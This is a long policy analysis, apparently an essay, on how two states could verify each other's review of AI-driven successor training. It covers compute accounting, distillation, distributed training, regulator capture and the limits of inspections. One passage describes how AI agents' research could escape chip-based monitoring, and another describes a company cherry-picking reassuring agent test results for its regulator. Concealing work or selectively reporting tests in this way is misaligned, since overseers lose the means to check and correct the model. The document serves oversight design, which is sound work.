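*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a note on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models were mostly trained with no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably fewer. The figure includes both pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the training that follows. A reply to the note points out that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released this year, so the very largest may have used more. Even so, backslashN calls the figure really bad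 news for agreements that depend on verifying compute.

On the assumptions used earlier for A's chips (10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation), a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 32,000 chips for 90 days. That is a large industrial project, but it would use only a small part of a leading company's computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. That much hardware could have finished the run in two and a half days, or over a quarter using 2.7% of its capacity. If B could explain only 95% of that computing, as in the earlier example, a frontier run would fit within the unexplained 5%.

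Compute accounting is probably easier for a state checking China than for China checking the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If China's total capacity is also much smaller, a training run of a given size would use a larger share of it and be easier to detect.

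### Where the rest of the computing goes

In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve users and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produce released models took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released.

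If OpenAI's proportions were similar in 2025, its final training runs took about 5% of its total computing spending. Their share of computing operations was probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, a rule about single large runs applies to a small part of the company's computing, and much of the AI-driven work would be in the rest, where agents propose and test ideas.

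The final run is also changing. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Companies rarely publish how much computing each stage takes, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds too little public data on the later stages to work out a trend. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed reinforcement learning using roughly as much computing as pre-training.

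Reinforcement learning makes it harder for an inspector to tell training from serving customers, because most of the work is generating text, which is also what chips do when they answer customers. It also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning. If B assumed 40% throughout, an honest company that did a lot of reinforcement learning would seem unable to explain most of its computing.

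A treaty would also have to define where a training run begins. A company can make a successor by giving an existing model another round of reinforcement learning. If the treaty counts only the new operations, the run may fall below the threshold. If it also counts the original pre-training, nearly every minor update to a large model will need approval.

### Whether progress needs large experiments

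Some historical evidence supports the case for chip monitoring. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that researchers needed a lot of computing to develop and validate the largest algorithmic advances and could not simply scale them up from smaller versions.

If the advantage of the next big idea grows with scale, as the transformer's did, A's agents could not tell how good the idea was without experiments large enough for B to notice. At 10^15 operations, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than the older LSTM to reach the same performance. At 3 × 10^16 it needed 26 times less, and extending the trend to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000. A researcher limited to the smallest experiments would have seen that the transformer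 was a good idea, but not that it would reshape the field.

The factor of 20,000 is uncertain, though. Epoch AI, which describes the comparison, notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the factor is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch also suspects that much of the recent progress came from better training data. Capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if every advance needs a larger run.

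Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the clearest way to get more capability from less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the original. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. An account of A's chips would omit most of the compute behind such a model, because another company, perhaps in B, had already used it to train the stronger model. That company would have recorded the exchanges as ordinary customer use.

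But distillation mainly passes on abilities that some model already has, so it could help A catch up with B but would be less useful for overtaking it. Even companies accused of relying on distillation still need to experiment. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. On balance, large experiments still seem necessary to advance the frontier, but not to reproduce what frontier models could do a year or two ago.

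### Many sites, and chips on no list

Developers no longer need to keep a training run in one building. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Those clusters belonged to single, well-organised projects, but more ambitious experiments have used much slower connections. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported training models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. That May, the startup Prime Intellect released the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2. Its reinforcement learning ran on contributors' computers around the world, although the team started from a model already trained by Alibaba.

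None of this proves that a state could train a frontier model on scattered chips. Even if one could, an account that adds up every registered chip would work as well for fifty sites as for one. Distributed training is a bigger problem for rules that depend on location, such as those that require slow links between groups of chips or allow training only at a few approved sites. Those rules rely on large runs needing fast connections, and researchers are steadily reducing that need.

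A register would have to cover far more than the famous laboratories. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Cloud companies rent out much of the rest, and Meta uses many chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

Some chips would be missing from the register. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Scher and colleagues' treaty proposal gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s. At that price, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a month if one owner had them all in working order. Probably no one does, but the calculation shows how much one smuggling route could matter.

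China could still declare chips smuggled into the country in breach of American law under a treaty, since its regulator may know where they are. But declaring them would mean admitting to the smuggling, and the US government might respond by demanding the chips back or punishing the buyers. If B wants a complete register, it may have to promise an amnesty for chips that A declares by a certain date.

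### The same chips and the same model

The discussion so far covers successor training in general, but A and B have promised to review AI-driven successor training specifically. Compute accounting has a gap there that better meters would not close.

Suppose a company in A has a million chips, half of them serving its best model to customers. It assigns 3,000 copies of that model to design the next one. If each chip can run four copies at a time (an invented figure), the copies need 750 chips, or 0.15% of the number serving customers. The chips run the model the same way whether it is answering customers or designing its successor. B could re-run a sample of the work to confirm that the declared model produced the declared text, but that wouldn't show who requested the work or why.

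The agents' experiments will need far more than 750 chips, and B can count those chips. However, an experiment uses the same computing whether an agent or a person ordered it, so B could see that A was doing a lot of research, but not who was directing it.

Chip counts are likely to become a less reliable measure each year of how much research the agents running on those chips could do. Capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to an item in *Our latest work*. Stewart also reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising rapidly.

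### Rules that inspectors could observe

A and B could drop the words "AI-driven" and review all large successor training. That would be simpler to check, but the regulators would have to examine every frontier model, and the rule would still not cover what agents do before a large run begins. The states could instead regulate something observable that tends to accompany AI-driven work.

| Possible rule | What inspectors could examine | Main weakness |
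|---|---|---|
| Cap on the computing a company uses to run its own models for research | Cost accounts, internal logins, and whether revenue fits the computing booked to customers | The company decides how to label each job |
| Cap on all of a company's experiments together | Chip-hours not spent on customers, with samples re-run | Restricts human-led research and safety research as well |
| Regular reports on AI's share of the research | Code repositories, agents' logs, spending on coding agents, interviews | Lines of code are countable, ideas are not |
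| Human approval of every large experiment | Sign-off records, and how many each person signs a day | Signing can become a formality |

A cap on internal use comes closest to the promise, but B could not enforce it from outside. Epoch's estimates of how companies divide their computing rely on partial disclosures. *AI Chip Users Documentation* says the estimate for Google DeepMind, somewhere between a third and two-thirds of Google's AI computing, involves "significant guesswork". Inspectors with access to the accounts could estimate the split much more accurately. Companies already separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, because investors want to know both. Denain and Wu, for example, took MiniMax's and Z.ai's research spending from the documents the two companies filed before listing their shares in Hong Kong. If a company booked 400,000 chips to customers but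 earned only enough to explain 250,000, inspectors could ask about the other 150,000, although free users might explain some of the gap.

The cap would also become less restrictive as models got cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year when models first reach a score and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. So costs would fall fastest for the abilities that regulators had most recently begun to worry about.

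But these figures are prices, which also fall because of competition and better hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes only about a threefold annual improvement to more efficient algorithms. If that rate applies to a cap set in chips, 10,000 chips would do after a year what takes 30,000 now. The two states would have to lower the cap every year to keep it equally strict.

A cap on experiments is easier to verify because B can measure the amount of computing without knowing its purpose. The cap should apply to the company's total, so that the company can't evade it by splitting the work into smaller pieces. It would also cover the stage at which agents find out which of their ideas work. However, it would slow a careful human team as much as it would slow a few thousand unsupervised agents, and safety researchers would have to compete with everyone else for the same allowance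 unless the treaty exempted them. With an exemption, B would again have to determine what the computing was for. Scher and colleagues go further and would ban certain research.

Reports on AI's share of research would work better as a warning than as a limit. Anthropic could count the code that Claude wrote, but it had to rely on polls and an AI judge to estimate how much faster people worked and who had the better ideas. A company that faced a ban at 90% would soon find a definition of AI's share that kept it below that threshold. It would have less reason to do so if a sharp rise led only to a closer review.

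Human approval is the simplest of these rules, and the easiest for a company to reduce to rubber-stamping. Inspectors could at least calculate how much time a reviewer had for each decision. A researcher who approves 200 experiments in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

None of the four is a good substitute on its own. The best available combination seems to be a cap on total experiments, with reports on AI's share used to decide which companies get a closer look. B could count the total, but A's regulator would still judge the purpose of the experiments, and B would have to check that judgement.

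### What a fixed threshold covers, and for how long

If the instruments worked as designed, compute accounting today would catch frontier successors that a company trains from scratch on registered chips, provided that B could explain well over 95% of the computing. It would catch large rounds of reinforcement learning less reliably. It would mostly miss small models distilled from large ones, and would entirely miss the agents' own research.

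Even the well-covered part shrinks if the threshold stays fixed, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. The relevant rate is the fall in training compute, not Roodman and Bye's fall in the cost of running a model. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold fall per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The 60× in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is a weighted average of trends at different capability levels. The median is about sixteenfold per year and is less affected by a few extreme trends.

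For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, the table shows when the number needed would fall below two fixed thresholds, the EU AI Act's 10^25 and the 10^24 above which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Time until it needs less than 10^25 | Time until it needs less than 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years |
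| Sixteenfold | 10 months | 20 months |
| Fiftyfold | 7 months | 14 months |

AI-driven research could itself shorten these times. If it doubled the pace of progress in training methods, a tenfold yearly fall would become hundredfold, and the year in the second row would become six months.

How much this matters depends on what B fears. If B fears losing the lead, it has more time than the table indicates. A company in A that trained a model with just under 10^25 operations next year would get roughly the capability that takes 10^26 now, but B's companies should have better models by then. If B fears the model itself, the table applies in full, because a system that can build its own successor without supervision is no safer when a better one exists elsewhere.

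Meanwhile, the same threshold would catch more and more routine work. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations. Extrapolating from there, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If other developers are using as little compute as Anthropic, those numbers are too high, but the count will probably still rise. A regulator with a fixed threshold would receive a growing number of applications that included fewer and fewer of the projects it was set up to review.

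A and B could agree to lower the threshold every year. If it fell tenfold annually, a threshold of 10^25 operations would become 10^24 after one year and 10^23 after two. Reaching the threshold in 90 days would take 3,200 chips now, 320 after one year and 32 after two. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months, so 320 chips would already be outside their scope. The register that Scher and colleagues propose would remain useful for longer, because it includes any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s. But if the computation needed for a training run also fell tenfold each year, a run that needs 10^26 operations today would fit on sixteen chips for 90 days in a little over three years. If it halved each year, that would take eleven years. Sixteen chips fill two ordinary servers, and the company's own staff would be best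 placed to notice what those servers were doing, along with A's regulator if it was paying attention.

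## Can outsiders tell a real review from a rubber stamp?

State B will sometimes have to judge from outside whether State A's regulator is paying attention. Governments have judged one another's aviation authorities and nuclear regulators for decades. Some of those judgements were badly wrong, and investigators who later gained access to the files found out why.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When a company designs an airliner, its own country's aviation authority certifies the design, and other countries usually accept most of that work instead of repeating it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and foreign authorities largely relied on its judgement. They had good reason to, because American airlines had an outstanding safety record and the FAA had more experience with large jets than almost anyone.

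Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. China grounded the model the day after the second crash and the European Union a day later, both before the FAA did on 13 March.

The FAA then invited other authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired its 28-person team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's. None of the FAA's members had worked on the MAX. The team spent two weeks going through certification documents that Boeing held.

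Like most aviation authorities, the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. The team did not object to this as long as the authority could supervise those employees. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had delegated a high percentage of the approvals, probably had too few specialists, and in some cases relied on engineers with limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the plane. The office knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

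MCAS started as a relatively benign function and became much more aggressive during development, but Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments. It submitted no document that evaluated MCAS as a complete function. MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), summarising the finding, reports that Boeing withheld key information from pilots and regulators.

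The FAA had correctly followed its rule for modified aircraft, under which it mainly examines the parts that change. The rule worked for individual changes but not for their combined effects. An auditor who asked only whether the FAA had followed its procedure would have found no fault on that point, which should worry anyone who designs an audit for B.

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among aviation authorities. The FAA set up a panel of independent experts, described in its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), to help with the redesign. Europe's regulator insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself. It reviewed the flight controls more widely, flew its own tests, and cleared the plane in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Canada added its own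 requirements. Neither regulator repeated the whole certification, and both went on accepting much of the FAA's work on other aircraft.

Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the Boeing 737 MAX until January 2023. China and the United States were in a trade dispute at the time, so an outsider could not easily tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns. B would have the same difficulty interpreting an unusually strict decision by A's regulator.

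### Japan before Fukushima

In 2007, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) oversaw Japan's reactors. It was part of an energy agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which outsiders could see on any organisation chart. They also knew that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had falsified safety records. Japan had responded by amending its laws and creating a new inspection body, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*.

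That June, at Japan's request, ten experts from nine countries visited with IAEA staff for six days. Their report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), found NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. It praised Japan for continually updating its legislation. The IAEA described such reviews as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other. Japan chose the scope, and NISA supplied a self-assessment and most of the documents.

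After an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 and three reactors melted down, Japan's parliament set up an inquiry with the legal right to demand evidence. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) blames collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO, and calls the regulators' independence "a mockery". NISA, one of the regulators, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all the plant's electricity and that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave no specific instructions to fix the problem.

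The inquiry also found something close to a written record of rubber-stamping. NISA told the power companies that they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write a report explaining why this was unnecessary. A foreign reviewer who read only that report would have seen a technical argument for a regulatory decision, and would have needed the correspondence to learn that the decision came first. The inquiry got the evidence only by using its legal powers, after NISA had failed to answer several requests.

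| Review | Time | What the reviewers could use | Main conclusion about the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA visit to Japan, 2007 | Six days, after a four-day preparatory visit | Documents from the regulator, interviews, one inspection they watched | Effectively independent |
| Japanese parliamentary inquiry, 2011–12 | Six months | Over 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, and a legal right to documents | Captured by the industry |
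| Review of the 737 MAX, 2019 | About five months, including four weeks together | Two weeks in the manufacturer's files, briefings from both sides | Unable to assess MCAS independently |

The 2007 mission did notice some real faults. According to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), a Japanese regulator who assisted a later IAEA team said that the 2007 mission had raised problems with inspections and that Japan never acted on them. Nobody could make Japan act, and Japan did not ask the IAEA to return to check before the disaster. B would learn more from what A did about last year's criticisms than from more praise.

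### A stricter regulator, and false data

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012 and placed the new regulator outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In November 2024, the new regulator refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because there might be active faults beneath it. ABC News' *Japanese regulators disqualify a reactor under post-Fukushima safety standards* reports that this was the first refusal under rules adopted in 2013. For eleven years, outsiders counting refusals would have learned almost nothing about the regulator. This refusal was informative because it virtually ended the operator's hopes of using the reactor again and came while the government was pressing for faster restarts.

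Chubu Electric was deceiving the same regulator about another plant, Hamaoka. It wanted to restart two reactors there, in an area where scientists expect a huge earthquake, and had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), the company told the regulator that it had generated 20 sets of simulated seismic waves and used the one closest to their average. In fact, employees first picked a wave they liked, then chose 19 others that made it look average. Outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

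The employees had many waves to choose from. NEI Magazine reports that a contractor selected favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases nearly 30,000. In 2023, the regulator broadly accepted the company's estimate. A reviewer who saw only the 20 chosen waves could have checked every calculation and found nothing wrong. Seeing the full set would have made the selection easier to detect. For example, if all 20 waves came from the weaker half of those generated, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than one in a million (0.5^20).

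An AI company could do the same. If it runs 1,000 tests on its agents and submits the 20 most reassuring ones, it can give A's regulator a file that is misleading even though every line is accurate. A's declarations should therefore include every test, in a form that the company can't edit afterwards. NEI Magazine reports that Hamaoka's operator collected and rewrote data for 69 of the 225 sets after the regulator had begun asking questions.

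The regulator learned that Chubu Electric had falsified data from a whistleblower's tip, submitted in February 2025 through a reporting system established under the nuclear law, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric’s Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026). Employees had tried to raise the matter inside the company in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The falsification had begun by about 2012. In September 2026, the company said it would withdraw its applications to restart the Hamaoka units, and its president and chairman announced their resignations.

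An IAEA team was in Japan from 26 January to 6 February (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026), three weeks after the scandal became public. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna later said the agency had observed "a highly independent regulator with clear leadership". That may well be true, but while independence protects a regulator from ministers and companies that want a particular answer, it does not help much if the data is false. B could therefore find that A's regulator is sincere, well staffed and free from pressure, and still have reason to doubt its approvals.

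### Smog, reactors and a cancelled share sale in China

China's campaign against air pollution shows how officials can mislead their own government. From 2013 to 2017, the central government set strict air quality targets and left local governments to meet them. Officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement because their careers also depended on economic growth.

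From 2008, the US embassy in Beijing gave outsiders some evidence of their own by publishing hourly readings from a monitor on its premises. These often looked much worse than the official description of the day's air. The embassy could raise doubts this way without inspecting any Chinese office, but its monitor covered only one place and could not show who had altered what.

The central government later switched cities to automatic monitors that sent their readings straight to Beijing. Reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by about 35% on average and stayed higher. The old figures must have been too low, because the air had not suddenly become worse. Local officials could still tamper with the new monitors. In Xi'an, some got into a station in 2016 and blocked the intake with cotton gauze, and a court later convicted them.

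Beijing also sent its own inspection teams to every province, beginning with a trial in Hebei around the start of 2016. The teams bypassed the local environmental offices, took complaints directly from the public and held thousands of officials to account. An AI company that brings a province jobs and prestige could get similar protection from local officials. In that case, A's national regulator would be deceived too, and might welcome help from B's instruments. But B's inspectors, unlike Beijing's, could not get officials dismissed.

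China's civil nuclear regulator, which some see as a model for AI, has a much better reputation, although it belongs to the environment ministry and is not politically independent. The IAEA's nuclear material inspectors do not judge its safety decisions, but the IAEA has sent separate teams to review the regulator, and the 2016 team called it effective. However, the IAEA had also praised NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator.

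The Chinese government's response to Fukushima is somewhat better evidence. It stopped approving new nuclear plants for about a year and a half while officials checked existing ones, even though it wanted many more reactors. However, the State Council, China's cabinet, made that decision, so the pause shows that the government took safety seriously, but not that the regulator could have insisted on it alone.

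A dispute at the Taishan nuclear plant in 2021 shows how little outsiders can sometimes conclude. Framatome, a French company that helped build the plant, warned the US government that the Chinese regulator was raising a radiation limit to keep a reactor running. The regulator replied that it had only approved a limit for gases in the cooling water and had not relaxed any limit outside the plant. Several weeks later, the operator shut the reactor down to examine damaged fuel rods. Without the working papers, foreigners could not tell whether the regulator had relaxed a rule until publicity made that awkward, or had made an ordinary technical judgement that was followed by an ordinary repair.

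A refusal is not always evidence of a real review. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payment company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin. Some writers on AI treaties cite the case as a sign that Chinese regulators bend to political pressure. If so, the pressure made them stricter. The company's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in public, but they also had serious reasons to worry about the company's lending. A refusal this expensive proves that the state is willing to hurt a national champion, but B would also want to know whether anyone assessed the application on its merits.

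On AI itself, outsiders have mostly official statements to judge by. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements such as Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". These are useful evidence that China might negotiate, but a government that meant to rubber-stamp every application could make the same statements.

### Pressure on American regulators

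B should judge an American regulator by the same standard, and US nuclear regulation offers a few examples. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1970s to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, which Japan did only after Fukushima. In January 2022, the commission rejected an application from the reactor startup Oklo because the company had not provided enough information about possible accidents.

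In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The following month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was removed without cause. The commission's founding statute did not change between April and July, but anyone deciding whether to refuse an application now had more reason to think about the consequences.

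This does not show that the commission has become a rubber stamp. Many people in the industry thought its reviews were needlessly slow, and a quick review can be a good one. A foreign observer can easily follow whether the commission kept its experienced reviewers, but would also have to find out whether they still asked difficult questions and whether applicants still had to change their designs, which is harder to do from abroad.

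Commercial pressure can be harder to see than a dismissal. Even without an order from the White House, Boeing's employees felt they should finish certifying the MAX. AI companies would probably put similar pressure on their regulator.

The FAA has since shown that it can impose a real cost on Boeing. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 a month and kept the limit until October 2025. Airlines and investors around the world could count the deliveries. B could check a limit like this much more easily than a promise of closer supervision, although the FAA imposed it only after an accident.

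### Signs that are hard to fake

A sign helps B only if a bad regulator would be much less likely to show it than a good one. Suppose B thinks A's regulator is equally likely to be sound or captured. If 95% of sound regulators and 90% of captured ones have a law guaranteeing their independence, finding such a law raises the chance that A's is sound from 50% to 51%. If 60% of sound regulators and 10% of captured ones have issued a refusal that seriously hurt a favoured company, finding such a refusal raises the chance from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but the cases suggest that such refusals are better evidence than such laws.

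Organisation charts were a poor guide to whether a review was real. NISA and China's nuclear regulator both belonged to ministries, while the FAA was not part of any organisation that built aeroplanes. In Japan's case the chart did give fair warning, because NISA's parent ministry promoted the industry that NISA regulated. The IAEA's reviewers saw this but accepted the assurance that, by law, the minister would put safety first. B should look harder if the chart shows a conflict of interest, but should not be much reassured if it shows none.

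Working files were the most useful evidence about past decisions. Investigators could see what the regulator knew, what it asked for and in what order, which a finished assessment can hide. But investigators need the relevant expertise to interpret the files. The 737 MAX team had no maintenance expertise, so it declined to judge whether the training for maintenance crews was adequate. B's auditors should also say what they could not judge.

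Technical capacity matters for both the regulator and the outsiders checking it. A regulator that can't run its own tests has to believe the applicant, as the FAA largely did with MCAS, and outsiders who can't run tests have to believe the regulator. Europe could check Boeing's redesign because it had its own test pilots and engineers, and the American embassy could question Beijing's air quality figures because it had bought a monitor. A and B have each promised to keep a regulator, so each should have people capable of examining the other's work.

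Staff who are protected when they dissent can reveal problems that aren't in the regulator's files. The Hamaoka case suggests that they need a way to complain to someone outside the organisation the complaint is about, since the company's own managers had rejected two earlier warnings. Reviewers at A's regulator should therefore be able to report a minister's interference to somebody who doesn't work for the minister. B can check whether such a channel exists and whether anyone has used it. If it has received no complaints after several years, it is more likely that the staff did not trust it than that nothing was wrong.

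Costly refusals are the easiest of these signs to observe from abroad, but Ant's cancelled share sale shows their main limitation. They are most convincing when the regulator also publishes technical reasons that outside experts can examine, as Japan's nuclear regulator did for the Tsuruga reactor.

### Failures that nobody hears about

All these lessons come from cases that became public, most of them because something went badly wrong. The Japanese inquiry acknowledged that many of the facts about collusion might never have come out without its investigation. If the tsunami had been a few metres lower, NISA might still be regulating Japan's reactors, and the 2007 visit might count as a success.

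Suppose 20 of the world's 100 regulators in some field are captured, and each of those 20 has a 1% chance per year of being exposed by a disaster. After ten years, outsiders would know of about two and might conclude that 98% of regulators were sound, when the true figure was 80%. Nobody knows the real numbers for any field. A state that is good at deception would not appear among the known cases.

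The bias also works in the other direction, because investigators search thousands of documents for warnings after a disaster and would probably find some in any regulator's files. Most aviation authorities delegate work to manufacturers, and many are short of specialists, yet few have certified a plane like the MAX. It is hard to tell which faults predict failure and which are merely common without equally thorough inquiries into regulators that have had no accident.

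A few regulators have looked for their own mistakes earlier. In 1992, insulation clogged part of the emergency cooling system at Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant, revealing a weakness the Swedish regulator had missed in its reviews. Nobody was hurt, but the regulator's director asked outsiders to assess how well the agency reviewed safety, and followed their advice. China's central inspection teams went further by visiting every province, including those with no known scandal, so they could find deception that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

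A and B could do something similar by choosing one approval a year at random and investigating it as thoroughly as if it had led to a disaster. The investigators would need the power to demand documents and question ministers, which Japan's inquiry had and the IAEA's visitors did not. They would also need to start with the company's raw test records, because if the regulator was deceived, as Japan's was over Hamaoka, its files will accurately record a review that relied on false information and reached the wrong conclusion.

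## How much access and certainty would be enough?

Investigators who could demand any document and question any minister would learn a great deal about State A's regulator, but also things that A has good reason to keep from State B. A will therefore offer less access than B wants, and B will have to decide how much doubt it can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice over nuclear tests in the early 1960s and never settled it, although at one point their proposals differed by only four inspections a year.

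### Evidence that gives away secrets

Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off. To show that it is complying, a state has to be open in ways it believes make it less secure. According to Daley, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. Access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later war.

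The trade-off is worst when forbidden and permitted work look alike and happen in the same place. A missile silo stands apart and has one purpose, so an inspector who sees it learns little else. A fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. Daley, who takes this comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, train a successor model and analyse intelligence.

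By counting A's chips, B would also learn how much computing power A could mobilise in a crisis. Electricity records could show whether a training run went ahead after the regulator refused it, but they could also reveal how often a company runs experiments and when its next model is due.

The regulator's files may be among the most sensitive evidence, even if they contain no model weights. A conscientious reviewer writes down exactly how the AI agents fail. If the inspected state's armed forces use the same model, those notes also reveal military weaknesses. A regulator that approves applications without reading them has no such notes and could open its files at little risk.

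Managed access limits what inspectors see during a visit, but B can still work out more afterwards. Daley points out that B could combine a series of harmless-looking totals with satellite images and records of hiring and chip purchases. B could also store the data and analyse it again with better AI, so A would have to consider what B might infer with its 2030 models from records A handed over in 2027. If A responds by sharing less, B has more doubts and asks for more access, which makes A more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

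Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. The approach would suit some questions about a regulator, such as whether two reviewers tested the agents before the decision, because a yes or no would reveal almost nothing about the model. It is much harder to establish whether the tests were any good without describing them.

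### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, and every visit could also be used for spying. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections, and both countries kept testing underground for decades.

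Daley argues that each number expressed a political judgement, not a scientific finding, about how much doubt a government should accept. In an invented example, instruments record 50 unexplained tremors a year on Soviet territory, five of them are secret tests, and a visit always reveals whether a tremor was a test. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 28% chance of exposing at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Seismologists could calculate these odds, but a government would still have to decide whether 55% was enough.

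Politicians could also choose which technical possibilities to stress. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects similar arguments over AI. An opponent of an agreement could cite the disguises that fooled power sensors in the laboratory, and a supporter could reply that they slowed training by more than a quarter.

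Daley suggests that the states test such claims together before their positions harden. They would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, have independent teams repeat the experiments, and give the most sensitive work to a panel that both sides trust. For nuclear tests, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but an AI version would have to work much faster.

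### The odds that would deter a cheat

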